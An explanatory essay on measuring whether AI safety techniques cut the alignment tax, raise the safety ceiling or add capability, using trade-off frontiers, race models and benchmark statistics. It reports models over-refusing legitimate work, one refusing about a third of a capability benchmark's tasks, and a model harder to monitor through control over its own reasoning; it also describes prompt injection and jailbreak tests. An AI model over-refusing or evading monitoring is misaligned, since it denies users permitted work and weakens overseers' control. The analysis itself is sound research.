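# Measuring whether an AI safety technique lowers cost, raises the safety ceiling or improves capability

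## Why the effects of a safety technique need telling apart

A safety technique is any change to an AI system's training, data, design or surroundings that is meant to reduce the harm the system can do. Examples include training a chatbot to decline requests for weapons instructions and running a second program that watches its conversations. A technique can lower the cost of a given level of safety, make a higher level attainable, or make the system more capable, meaning better at tasks in general. Many techniques do more than one of these, so a higher safety score alone doesn't show which effects a technique had.

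OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, when it was the most capable model the company had deployed broadly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, covers a test of indirect prompt injection, an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping that a model reading it on a user's behalf will obey them. With Astra, the rate of successful defense rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell from about one in 27 to about one in 480.

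Three explanations fit the figure, and all of them could be partly true. First, the training method may have improved. OpenAI used new robustness training for Astra, though it mentions this mainly in connection with jailbreaks, where the user tries to talk a model into something it should refuse. Second, OpenAI may have used an existing method more heavily. It defends against injections with adversarial training, in which an automated attacker called GPT-Red keeps inventing attacks and the model trains on resisting them, and it scaled this up for Astra. A program that writes attacks is presumably much cheaper than people who do, so a developer can afford to run it for longer. Third, Astra may be a stronger model. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reported 72.6% for Astra at about 40 minutes a task, against 65.7% and about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A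 model that keeps better track of what its user wanted should also be harder to divert with an instruction planted in an email.

It matters which explanation is right. If the method improved, other developers can copy it. If OpenAI ran a cheap method for longer, the lesson is mostly about cost. If Astra is just a stronger model, the gain would have appeared without any safety research, and it came with new dangers. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is also harder to monitor than Sol, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges, partly because it has more control over its own written reasoning.

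Sometimes the cause of a better safety score is clear. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes tests of several variants of the model. An early variant with its external filters switched off rarely refused the requests in a test of biological misuse. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. Greater capability can hardly explain the increase in refusals, because the variants shared one underlying model and differed in their safeguards. Newer models also don't always score better. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had.

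### How developers train and test a model

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and gains most of its knowledge. The pretrained model can continue almost any text, including dangerous text, but it is a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a usable assistant and includes most of what people call safety training.

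Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a central method of post-training. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF counts as a safety technique because raters can mark down harmful answers, but raters also prefer correct answers. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) pointed out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that training on people's preferences across summarizing, question answering and coding can amount to making a model generally more intelligent, because users like smarter models.

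Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. It works well when the purpose of a request is clear, but many requests are ambiguous. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (August 2025) gives the example of a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person asking may have a school project or may be building a bomb. To address this, OpenAI shifted the focus of training from the request to the reply, so that the model helps as far as it can within safety limits.

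Reasoning models go through a further kind of reinforcement learning, which trains them to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI says this helps a model follow the company's rules and resist attempts to get around them, and also makes its answers more helpful. If so, the same training run raises both the capability score and the safety score, and nobody can classify it as only a capability improvement or only a safety improvement.

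Developers measure what the training has achieved with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring them. They report results on capability benchmarks, such as OSWorld, in a fairly standard way, but at least in 2024 each developer reported its own narrow selection of safety results. In response, *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combined five safety benchmarks, covering subjects from violence and fraud to deception, and tested 24 models on them. It cited a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, of which only 12 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. With so many to choose from, a developer can find a benchmark on which its model looks good.

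Jailbreak tests can overstate how much a new model improves on older ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training taught it to refuse. For one of Astra's tests, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts designed to break its past models. Older models score badly on these prompts by construction, as OpenAI notes, so part of the gap between old and new models comes from the choice of prompts. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker that had supplied none of the training data, but this guards against a separate problem, that a model may have learned to resist only the tricks of the attacker it trained against.

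The opposite failure is over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. A benchmark that counts only refusals of harmful requests rewards this, since a model that refused everything would get the top score. The index that Artificial Analysis (*Toward a safer future*, 2026) launched in December therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Over-refusal also keeps users from getting work done. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that evaluators found the model refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a capability benchmark of long tasks. The model flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to another model. A developer can also improve on one measure while getting worse on the other. In June 2026 Anthropic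 reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refused more.

### Who needs the distinction

Researchers need to tell these effects apart when they choose what to work on. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise them to weigh how important, neglected and tractable a problem is. Work that mainly makes models more capable scores poorly on neglectedness, because the whole industry already funds it. The choice between lowering the cost of safety and raising its ceiling is less obvious, and depends on why systems are unsafe now. Lowering the cost helps most if developers know a good method but leave it out because of its cost. It doesn't help if the best known method fails however much developers spend on it.

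A funder who wants safety to advance faster than capability, an aim called differential progress, can be misled by a higher safety score. Suppose a grant pays for a training method that makes models smarter, and the smarter models do better on a safety benchmark. The grantee can truthfully report a higher score, but safety may not have gained on capability, and the next grant may go to more of the same work. In 2024, researchers examined how far this worry applies by correlating safety benchmark scores with general capability across many models.

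Developers usually decide what goes into a product with a competitor close behind. OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behavior to all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". The monitoring does not make the model better at its tasks, so a company will pay for it only if it cares about the risk or is required to. Developers need much less persuasion to adopt a technique that also improves the product. But a developer that adopts one for that reason may do no more, and end up well short of the safety it could have achieved.

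### Where the question comes from

The idea that safety has a cost came first. In February 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and writer, published a page called "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time", where the cost is time. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most kinds of task.) The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry lists the page as further reading. The computer scientist Paul Christiano popularized the phrase "alignment tax" in a talk at the EA Global conference in San Francisco in August 2019, and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. Christiano uses "alignment" to mean that an AI system is trying to do what its operator wants. He said there may be some tension between having a system that robustly tries to do this and having one that is competent, and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment", as quoted in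 Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry.

Christiano shared the slides in a 2019 post, *AI alignment landscape*. Commenting on it, the researcher Rohin Shah described the alignment tax as the extra technical cost of safety. The forum LessWrong's description of the tax includes money, developer time, computing power and lost performance. It also describes two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system. The maximum tax means that aligning a system removes all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and none. For cases in between, Christiano distinguished between getting companies and governments to pay the tax and doing research to lower it. *The case for a negative alignment tax* later speculated that aligning a system could make it more capable, which would be better than having no tax.

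The argument for lowering the alignment tax is partly about competition. In a 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, also quoted by Wiktionary, Ouyang and colleagues wanted a procedure without a tax, because a tax gives people a reason to use unaligned models that are more capable.

A tax, though, measures only what the developer gives up for safety, not how much safety the developer gets in return. It can also appear to be zero when a technique reduces performance but offsets the loss by making the model smarter.

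Hendrycks and Mazeika, then at UC Berkeley and the University of Illinois, distinguished safety gains that come with added capability from those that don't. Suppose a researcher starts from model A and wants a better score on some safety metric. Models B and C both reach that score, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable. A paper that reported only the safety metric would present B and C as equally successful. Hendrycks and Mazeika regard B as the clearer improvement, because greater intelligence helps a system avoid mistakes but also helps it do damage, whether by itself or under malicious direction. They called the added capability in C a capability externality, meaning a side effect of pursuing safety.

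They asked researchers to measure a method's effect on the safety metric, and then its effect on things that go along with general capability, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, or reward in Atari games. They thought safety research should improve safety by more than it would have improved anyway as models got better at everything. They added that capability is not bad in itself, and they thought a "safety vs. capabilities" framing was counterproductive.

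Some researchers object that nobody can study the dangers of very capable systems without first building more capable systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems can be studied already, and that safety researchers can let others advance capability and use the results when they arrive. Capability research has had plenty of money and talent since 2022, which supports leaving it to others. Their suggestion that more cautious researchers avoid capability externalities altogether is harder to accept as a general rule. RLHF might be worth having for its effect on safety even though it also improves capability, and a strict rule would count that improvement against it. Hendrycks and Mazeika also make a milder proposal, which is to improve the ratio of safety to capability, but they use the term "ratio" loosely and give no units for calculating it.

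## Three kinds of safety progress, defined as changes in a trade-off

As a system gets safer, further safety gains require giving up more performance, which a single ratio of safety to capability hides. Stopping a chatbot's worst answers may barely reduce its performance, while removing its last few failures may make it useless to ordinary users. The trade-off frontier is a curve that shows this change. It gives the best performance a developer can attain at each level of safety with its resources and the techniques now known. To draw it, we would plot the performance and safety of every system the developer could build, then connect the best performers at each level of safety.

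Economists call such a line a Pareto frontier. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that improve themselves, explains that at any point on the line, a developer can gain capability only by giving up some alignment, and vice versa. A system that falls short of the line is a poor choice because the developer could have more of one without losing any of the other.

The alignment tax can be calculated from the frontier. Let P(s) be the best performance at safety level s, and let s₀ be the safety level of the untreated system, which has had no safety work. The tax at level s is then P(s₀) − P(s). *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) calculates the tax for language models in the same way, subtracting the score on general tests after safety training from the score before it. Safety also takes money and time, but performance is enough for the definitions.

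A technique brings a cost reduction if it lowers the tax at a level of safety that developers could already reach. It raises the safety ceiling if it lets developers reach a level that was previously unattainable, however large a tax they accepted. It brings a capability gain if it raises P(s₀), the performance of a system that has had no safety work. The ceiling is meaningful only for systems that still do a useful amount of work, because a system that refuses everything or is switched off does no harm.

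Much of what developers do to make a product safer changes none of these. When a company tightens the filter that blocks dangerous requests, the product becomes safer but more users lose legitimate answers. The company has moved along the frontier to a point that was already available. *SAHOO* describes this for training, where stronger or weaker constraints give different points on one frontier. Claude Sonnet 5, which refused more malicious coding requests than its predecessor but also more harmless ones, may be another example. A company below the frontier can also catch up by adopting a method that its competitors already use, which benefits its users but teaches the field nothing new.

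### An invented example

In this invented example, each pair of numbers gives a system's performance and then its safety, both out of 100. With no safety effort, developers can build a system at (80, 60). With the best known techniques, they can reach (76, 80) or (68, 90), but they can't get safety above 90. Researchers then develop three new techniques, A, B and C.

| Performance attainable | at safety 60 (untreated) | at safety 80 | at safety 90 | at safety 97 | Loss at safety 80 |
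|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old frontier | 80 | 76 | 68 | out of reach | 4 |
| With technique A | 80 | 78 | 74 | out of reach | 2 |
| With technique B | 80 | 76 | 68 | 60 | 4 |
| With technique C | 84 | 80 | 72 | out of reach | 4 |

Technique A is a cost reduction. The untreated system performs as before, but reaching safety 80 now lowers performance by 2 points instead of 4, and reaching 90 lowers it by 6 instead of 12. Technique B raises the safety ceiling from 90 to 97, but reaching 97 lowers performance by 20 points. Technique C is a capability gain. It raises performance by 4 points at every safety level, so the performance lost in reaching a given level stays the same.

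Distinguishing A from C requires measuring the untreated system as well as the system at safety 80. With A, the performance lost relative to the untreated system falls from 4 to 2. With C, it stays at 4, because the untreated system improves by as much as the safe one. A researcher who tested only at safety 80 would see performance rise from 76 to 78 with A and to 80 with C, and could wrongly conclude that both reduce the loss and that C reduces it more.

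The baseline has to include the new technique's effect on capability. If the researcher compared C's safe system with the old untreated system, safety would seem not to reduce performance, because both score 80. Comparing systems of equal performance doesn't distinguish A from C either. If the frontier runs straight between the listed points, both techniques raise safety from 80 to 85 at performance 76. Technique B would look useless to anyone who tested only at 80 or 90. Classifying a technique therefore requires several points on the curve and an untreated baseline.

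The difference between A and C matters most when competitors adopt the technique too. A developer that stays at performance 76 to be safer starts out 4 points behind a rival that makes no safety effort. If everyone adopts C, the gap grows to 8 points, whereas if everyone adopts A, it stays at 4 and the developer is safer than before.

Published results rarely include enough points. *PolicyAlign* (2026) tests a way of training models directly on a written safety policy. One of the models tested was a three-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Before the training, it gave harmful answers at an average rate of 19.3% across four tests and scored 24.7 on general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers cut the harm rate to 5.6% but also cut general ability to 21.3. PolicyAlign cut the harm rate to 4.7% and kept general ability at 24.8. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers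 harmless requests that look dangerous, the original model scored 92.0, PolicyAlign 90.0 and ordinary fine-tuning 73.2.

This looks like a cost reduction, and a large one compared with ordinary fine-tuning. But each method has only one data point, so the figures don't show the highest safety PolicyAlign could reach if a developer applied it more strongly. They also don't rule out a small capability gain that offset a small loss. The "untreated" model had also had some safety training, since Meta had already turned it into an assistant.

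Researchers can get more points from each training run by saving copies of the model along the way. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) used six copies from each of two training methods: fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Both were meant to make the model give less weight to power as a value, and the tax was the disturbance to its other values. Discarding every copy that another one beat left a separate frontier for each method. The frontier for the field would follow whichever method is better at each point.

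### Why a safety gain may not make products safer

The frontier shows what developers could do, but they may use a new technique for something other than safety. Robert Trager and four co-authors studied this in a 2022 working paper, and the research group Modeling Cooperation built the paper's safety-performance trade-off model into a web app. In the app's introductory puzzle, researchers find a way to align many AI systems with little loss of performance, and every company and government learns of it. The puzzle is why deployed systems are as risky a few years later as they were before.

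Its answer is risk compensation, the habit of taking more risk once an activity has become safer. Cyclists with helmets may ride a little faster, but this usually cancels only part of the benefit. AI companies also have rivals, and will take on risk to outcompete them. In the invented example, a developer at (76, 80) that adopts technique A can keep its performance at 76 and raise its safety to 85, or keep its safety at 80 and gain 2 points of performance, which uses up the whole safety gain. Something similar could happen with Claude Fable 5, which refused about a third of the tasks on one capability benchmark. A more accurate filter would let Anthropic block more dangerous requests or turn away fewer scientists, and customers would press for the second.

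The model includes a performance boundary, beyond which more performance is prohibitively expensive. A developer at the boundary can't trade its safety gain for more performance, so the full gain goes to reducing risk. Oddly, small safety improvements may therefore do the most good at companies that care little about safety, because they are the ones likely to be at the boundary, as Modeling Cooperation points out. More careful companies hold some performance back, so small improvements there may change nothing, and only large ones are sure to help.

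Competition makes risk compensation worse, but even a developer with no rivals may respond to safety work by deploying more capability. Suppose the developer chooses how much capability C to deploy, and its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), where S is the amount of safety work done by others. Its payoff is C if it avoids a catastrophe and zero otherwise. Its expected payoff, C × e^(−C/S), is highest when C equals S. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is then e^(−1), or about 37%, whatever the value of S. If researchers double the safety work, the developer deploys twice the capability and the risk stays the same.

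Two changes to the assumptions alter this result. If the developer also values a world without AI, say at 1 unit, it chooses C = S − 1, and more safety work makes catastrophe more likely. At S = 1 it deploys nothing and there is no risk. At S = 2 the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 61%, and at S = 4 it is 47%. If instead C has a maximum, which is the performance boundary again, more safety work reduces the risk once the developer has reached that maximum.

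Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, found a similar reversal in a race between two states. Each state can deploy the most powerful version of a technology it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. In one of their numerical cases, where the states are only moderately hostile, both always deploy the most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Above about 20%, one possible outcome is that neither ever does. A safety technique that cut the risk per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Further cuts would reduce the total risk, because both states would already be deploying the most powerful version. Hostile rivals reach that stage sooner, so safety research is more likely to reduce the total risk when hostility is high.

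Modeling Cooperation thinks an increase in total risk is highly unlikely in practice, because in its model that requires both a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for who wins. The rule for who wins matters in other models too. In a well-known 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer's performance is its capability minus its investment in safety, and the best performer always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let chance partly decide the winner and found that developers then have less reason to cut corners. Their version seems more realistic, because progress in AI depends on many things besides how much a company skimps on safety.

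Safety progress may also make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Once the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If safety advances faster, firms can safely develop AI faster, so each gives up less by staying at the safe pace. This makes both firms more likely to hold back out of self-interest alone. But racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

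There is less evidence on how people behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game that imitated an AI race. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more readily, and players also reacted to what their opponent had just done. This supports the assumption that competition changes how much risk people accept, though playing a game is very different from making decisions on a company's board. Rinehart (2026) argues in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that, in the real industry, the pressure to release new models has instead given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. Both could be right if competition leads companies to improve the safety that customers notice and neglect the rest. None of this work measures how much of a safety gain AI companies have traded for performance.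 Some trading seems likely wherever a company is visibly holding performance back.

As Modeling Cooperation notes, the trade-off model also leaves out the possibility that a safety improvement leads to technology that pushes the performance boundary outward. The model can therefore describe technique A but not technique C.

A related model allows for both. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) assumes that a developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. In slightly simplified notation, performance is p = b × (compute spent on performance)^β, and safety is s = a × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ p^θ. The exponent θ sets how steep the trade-off is. If θ is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe, and the tax is large. If θ is zero or negative, the tax is small or absent. This could be true of self-driving cars, since few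 people would buy one that crashed.

A cost reduction in this model is a rise in a or a fall in θ. A capability gain is a rise in b. When θ is above zero, a rise in b also lowers safety unless the developer moves some compute from capability to safety, so a capability gain need not leave safety unchanged as technique C does. Cheaper compute can also lower safety. If a developer doubles its spending on both safety and capability, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α−θβ), so it falls whenever θ is greater than α/β. The model has no safety ceiling because it assumes that enough compute can achieve any level of s, which is optimistic for problems that nobody knows how to solve.

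### How much safety a system needs

A developer can know what it gives up for each level of safety and still not know which level is enough. A system that can design weapons needs far more protection than one that can only summarize documents. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt accounts for this with a safety tax function, which gives the investment in safety needed to avert the danger at each level of capability. Cotton-Barratt measures both safety and capability by the money or research time needed to reach them, so a tax of 10% means spending one dollar on safety for every ten spent on capability. This is a different quantity from the performance points lost in the invented example.

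The shape of the function depends on the problem. Fire-resistant materials work in large buildings as well as small ones, so once builders have them, the investment needed levels off. In computer security, new technology keeps creating new ways to attack, so the investment needed keeps rising. Many problems are in between, and their solutions need a small investment indefinitely. Because risk is a matter of degree, a full picture has a separate curve for each level of risk that people might accept. The curves are far apart when nobody knows how hard the problem is, which may be the case with AI.

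The highest point matters most for whether companies and governments can cope, since they might easily agree to spend 0.1% on safety but find it very hard to spend many times what they spend on capability. A sudden peak would be harder to manage than a gradual one. *AI safety tax dynamics* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) places the peak at systems mildly to moderately more intelligent than people. Systems around the human level would struggle to gain power against companies that watch for it. By the time systems are much stronger, researchers would have worked out much of the theory and practised applying it. In between, AI may be automating capability research faster than safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. Cotton-Barratt has limited confidence in this account. The argument about the strongest systems seems weakest, since it assumes that the dangerous middle period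 goes well enough for researchers to learn from it.

If the picture is roughly right, a technique's value can depend on when it arrives. A cost reduction lowers the curve, and helps most near the peak. A capability gain moves a developer along the curve towards more capable systems, which raises the required tax before the peak. A safety ceiling would appear as a point where the curve turns vertical, because no amount of spending is enough beyond that capability. Safety takes time as well as money. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that when developers race, researchers have less time to study systems at each level of capability, so they know less about safety when the next level arrives.

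### Who decides how much safety to buy

A better frontier helps only if developers use it. In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Redwood Research, 2026), Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two ways to make AI safer. One is to improve safety techniques, so that developers gain more safety for the usefulness they give up. The other is to increase a developer's safety budget, the amount of usefulness it is willing to give up for safety.

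Techniques A and C differ in how much safety a developer gets for a fixed loss of performance. Suppose a developer will give up 4 points of performance compared with the untreated system. On the old frontier, it gets a safety score of 80. Technique A raises that to about 85. Technique C leaves it at 80, but the product performs better. Technique B doesn't help this developer, because using it would mean giving up 20 points.

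Shlegeris does see an indirect safety benefit from a capability gain. If each further advance is worth less to a developer than the one before, a more capable developer will choose to spend more on safety. Advances leak to competitors through products and people who change jobs, which weakens this effect. It also depends on the developer weighing the risks sensibly.

That condition is the model's main limit, as Shlegeris acknowledges. The model works well for a reasonable developer in a hurry, which shares safety advocates' concerns but has a dangerous competitor close behind. It also works when employees who understand the risks can bargain with the company, for instance by threatening to leave, and choose which concessions they get. In both cases, someone picks the measures that add the most safety for what the developer gives up.

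But if the reasonable developer shares the advocates' values, and counts both the harm its own AI might do and the harm a competitor's might do, it has already struck the balance the advocates would want. Persuading it to spend more on safety would then be a mistake. A better technique would still help, and so would easing the pressure to hurry.

The model fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs. A company facing uninformed critics will adopt whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may do little for safety. Outside assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, and lawmakers have to choose verifiable measures in advance. The model would apply again under a rule that capped the yearly risk of an AI takeover, because companies would then look for the cheapest real reduction in risk. Shlegeris thinks such a rule is implausible, because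 any government that believed companies were running the risks Shlegeris expects, around 10% or 20% a year, would take much more drastic action.

A technique can therefore lower cost and still go unused, while a worse one spreads because outsiders can check it. Shlegeris gives this as one reason for interest in AI control, a family of methods meant to prevent harm even from a model working against its developer. Outsiders can test these safeguards more reliably than they can test whether a model is aligned.

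### Cases that strain the definitions

Under these definitions, a technique can have more than one effect. One that gave (84, 60), (82, 80) and (78, 90) would raise untreated performance by 4 points and halve the loss at safety 80. Calling it just a safety technique or just a capability technique would leave out one of these effects, so it is better to report the change in untreated performance, the change in loss at a stated level of safety, and the change in the ceiling.

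Measurement is harder when a technique's effects can't be switched on separately, as with the training of reasoning models. There is no obvious system that has had only the capability part, so researchers have to build one, for instance by repeating the training without the safety rules, and the result depends on what they leave out.

A technique's effect can also change from one kind to another as systems become more capable. While people can still follow AI-written code on their own, a tool that helps them find mistakes in it only saves them time, so it reduces cost. Once the code is too intricate for anyone to check unaided, the same tool raises the ceiling, because it allows a level of safety that no number of reviewers could provide without it. Techniques can also lose their effect. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, and if that continues, the safety attainable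 through monitoring alone will fall as models improve. A claim about a technique should therefore name the system it applies to.

Whether a technique lowers the cost or raises the ceiling also depends on how much performance a product needs. Technique B's system has a performance of 60, so it makes a new level of safety available to a company whose customers will accept 60, but not to one whose customers insist on 65. A later technique that brought the same safety at a performance of 66 would raise the ceiling for the second company but only lower the cost for the first.

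A subtler problem is that the trade-off looks different depending on the scale used to measure safety. On the old frontier, raising safety from 60 to 80 lowers performance by 4 points, and raising it from 80 to 90 lowers performance by another 8, so the performance lost per point of safety quadruples. Measured as failure rates, the same changes are a fall from 40% to 20% and then from 20% to 10%. Each step halves the failures, and the second halving loses only twice as much performance as the first. Both measures are valid, and which is more useful depends on how the harm happens. If each failure does separate harm, the number of failures is what counts, and the last few points may matter little. If an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works, the proportional fall is more informative.

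Some conclusions still hold when the safety scale changes, provided that the new scale keeps systems in the same order. Technique A still performs better than the old methods at each level of safety above that of the untreated system, and B still reaches a level that was previously unreachable. The amount of safety gained for each point of performance lost, however, depends on the scale. *SAHOO* proposes a figure of this kind, the Capability Alignment Ratio, which divides a system's improvement in quality by its alignment drift. The ranking of two systems on this ratio can change with the measure of drift.

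The choice of performance scale can change the conclusion about technique C. Measured in points, the performance loss at safety 80 is 4 both before and after C. Measured in errors, the old safe system makes 24 and the untreated one makes 20, an increase of 20%. With C the numbers are 20 and 16, an increase of 25%, so the tax has risen slightly. Anyone who reports that a technique left the tax unchanged should say how they measured performance, and preferably have chosen that measure before seeing the results.

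A safety score usually combines several tests, and how they are combined depends on someone's priorities. PolicyAlign beat ordinary fine-tuning on the average of four tests, but did worse on WildJailbreak, a collection of attempts to trick a model, with a harm rate of 11.2% compared with 9.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. A developer worried mostly about such tricks would have to weigh PolicyAlign's better average against its slightly weaker defense.

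## How the cost of a safety technique is measured

In practice developers don't know the trade-off curve, and safety has costs besides lost performance. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's safety team, described three costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a drop in the model's capability. The first InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, scored lower than GPT-3 on some tests of question answering and translation. A development tax is the researchers' time, computing power and payments to human raters that alignment requires. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5% to 20% of GPT-3's development cost. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to turn a pretrained model into one aligned enough to release. This was about nine months for GPT-3, but by the time of the post OpenAI needed about three, because it could reuse code and data.

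Benchmarks can detect only the performance tax, and only part of it. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that interfered with some legitimate uses, which a test of picture quality would not detect. Benchmarks can also miss a benefit. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, because a model that only continues text is hard to work with.

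The other two taxes show up in budgets and schedules. Leike thought most of InstructGPT's development cost would have been similar for a model ten times larger, so the development tax may shrink as a share of the total as models get more expensive. This stops being true once the old alignment methods no longer work on newer models, as Leike expected. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which tests adding synthetic text about AI to a model's pretraining data, also counts difficulty of implementation as part of a technique's tax. A busy engineering team may well prefer a slightly worse method that fits its existing pipeline.

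### Before minus after

Researchers usually calculate the performance tax as the score on a stated set of general tests before safety training minus the score after, so it is negative if the model improved. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on making reasoning models safer, replaces negative values with zero. This is harmless for a single well-measured result but misleading in an average. Suppose a technique has no effect and each measurement has a typical chance error of 2 points. About half the results will be negative, and replacing those with zero produces an average tax of about 0.8 points.

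The measured cost also depends on which model supplies the "before" score. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* defines cost as a drop from the pretrained model's score, but its experiments start from the "Instruct" versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Like PolicyAlign's experiments, they therefore measure the cost of adding more safety training to an assistant, not the whole cost of safety. If they started from the raw pretrained model, learning to follow instructions would raise many scores by enough to hide a loss from the safety training.

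The ideal baseline is a model that had all of the same training except the safety part. Sun and colleagues use this baseline when they analyse a single step of training. Their method trains on safety data and reasoning problems together, so they compare each step with the one that the reasoning problems alone would have produced. Suppose a model starts at 50 on a reasoning test, would reach 58 with reasoning problems alone, and reaches 55 with both. It has gained 5 points since the start, so there appears to be no safety tax, but it is 3 points below the ideal baseline.

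Developers sometimes already have a similar version of a model with fewer safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that Anthropic used a "helpful-only" snapshot of that model, which had learned to help but not to refuse, when checking its tests of dangerous capabilities. Anthropic also describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model, with Fable carrying extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Comparing them would isolate the cost of those safeguards, but not of any safety training that both versions went through.

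### Chance and refusals

Many reported taxes are only a few points, and chance can easily produce a difference of that size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample of all the questions it could have contained. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is √(p(1−p)/n). Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, applies this to HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems. For a model that solves half of them, the standard error is about 4 points, and the gap between two such models has to be about 11 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The standard error shrinks slowly as tests get longer. *evalci* (2026) points out that even with a few thousand questions, a 2-point gap is often too small to distinguish from chance.

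Researchers can detect smaller differences without adding questions. If the treated and untreated models answer the same questions, researchers can compare them question by question, which removes most of the variation caused by some sets of questions being harder than others. They can also average several attempts at each question, because a model's answers vary between attempts. On HumanEval, either step alone cuts the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to 8, and both together cut it to between 2 and 4. Question-by-question comparison is especially useful for measuring a tax, because a model and its safety-trained version tend to succeed and fail on the same questions.

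When a test asks several questions about one passage, the answers are not independent. On DROP, a reading test of this kind, Miller found a standard error three times as large as the simple formula gives. Training results also vary by chance, so a tax measured on one training run partly reflects that variation. A finding of "no significant loss" on a small test may be compatible with a loss of several points, so reporting the largest loss that the data don't exclude would be more useful.

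Refusals raise a different problem, because the model may be able to do the task it refuses. Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work, therefore published two sets of scores for Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. One set included the answers of Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when Fable refuses, and the other counted every refusal as a failure. The Agents' Last Exam evaluators also compared models on only the tasks that Fable had completed by itself.

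The way refusals are scored can greatly change the measured tax. Suppose a model would solve 60% of the tasks on a test without safeguards. With them, it refuses 35% of the tasks, and the fallback model solves 40% of those. If the refused tasks are as hard as the rest, the tax is zero when they are excluded (a score of 60%), 7 points when the fallback answers count (53%) and 21 points when refusals count as failures (39%). A customer who automatically gets the fallback answer loses 7 points. Excluding refused tasks is useful for finding out whether safety training has damaged the model's underlying ability, but the resulting zero shouldn't be reported as the tax of the product's safeguards.

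### When the developer wants the score to fall

Some techniques are meant to make a model worse at something. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) suppresses knowledge by altering a model's internal activity as it runs. On WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, the model Zephyr-7B fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to what guessing would give. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it fell from 58.90% to 58.05%.

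Only the 0.85-point drop on MMLU looks like a tax, and even that is uncertain. MMLU has about 16,000 questions, but a gap still has to reach about 1.1 points to be statistically significant unless the results are compared question by question. Averaging the two tests would overstate the tax at almost 9 points, because nearly all of that drop is the intended effect.

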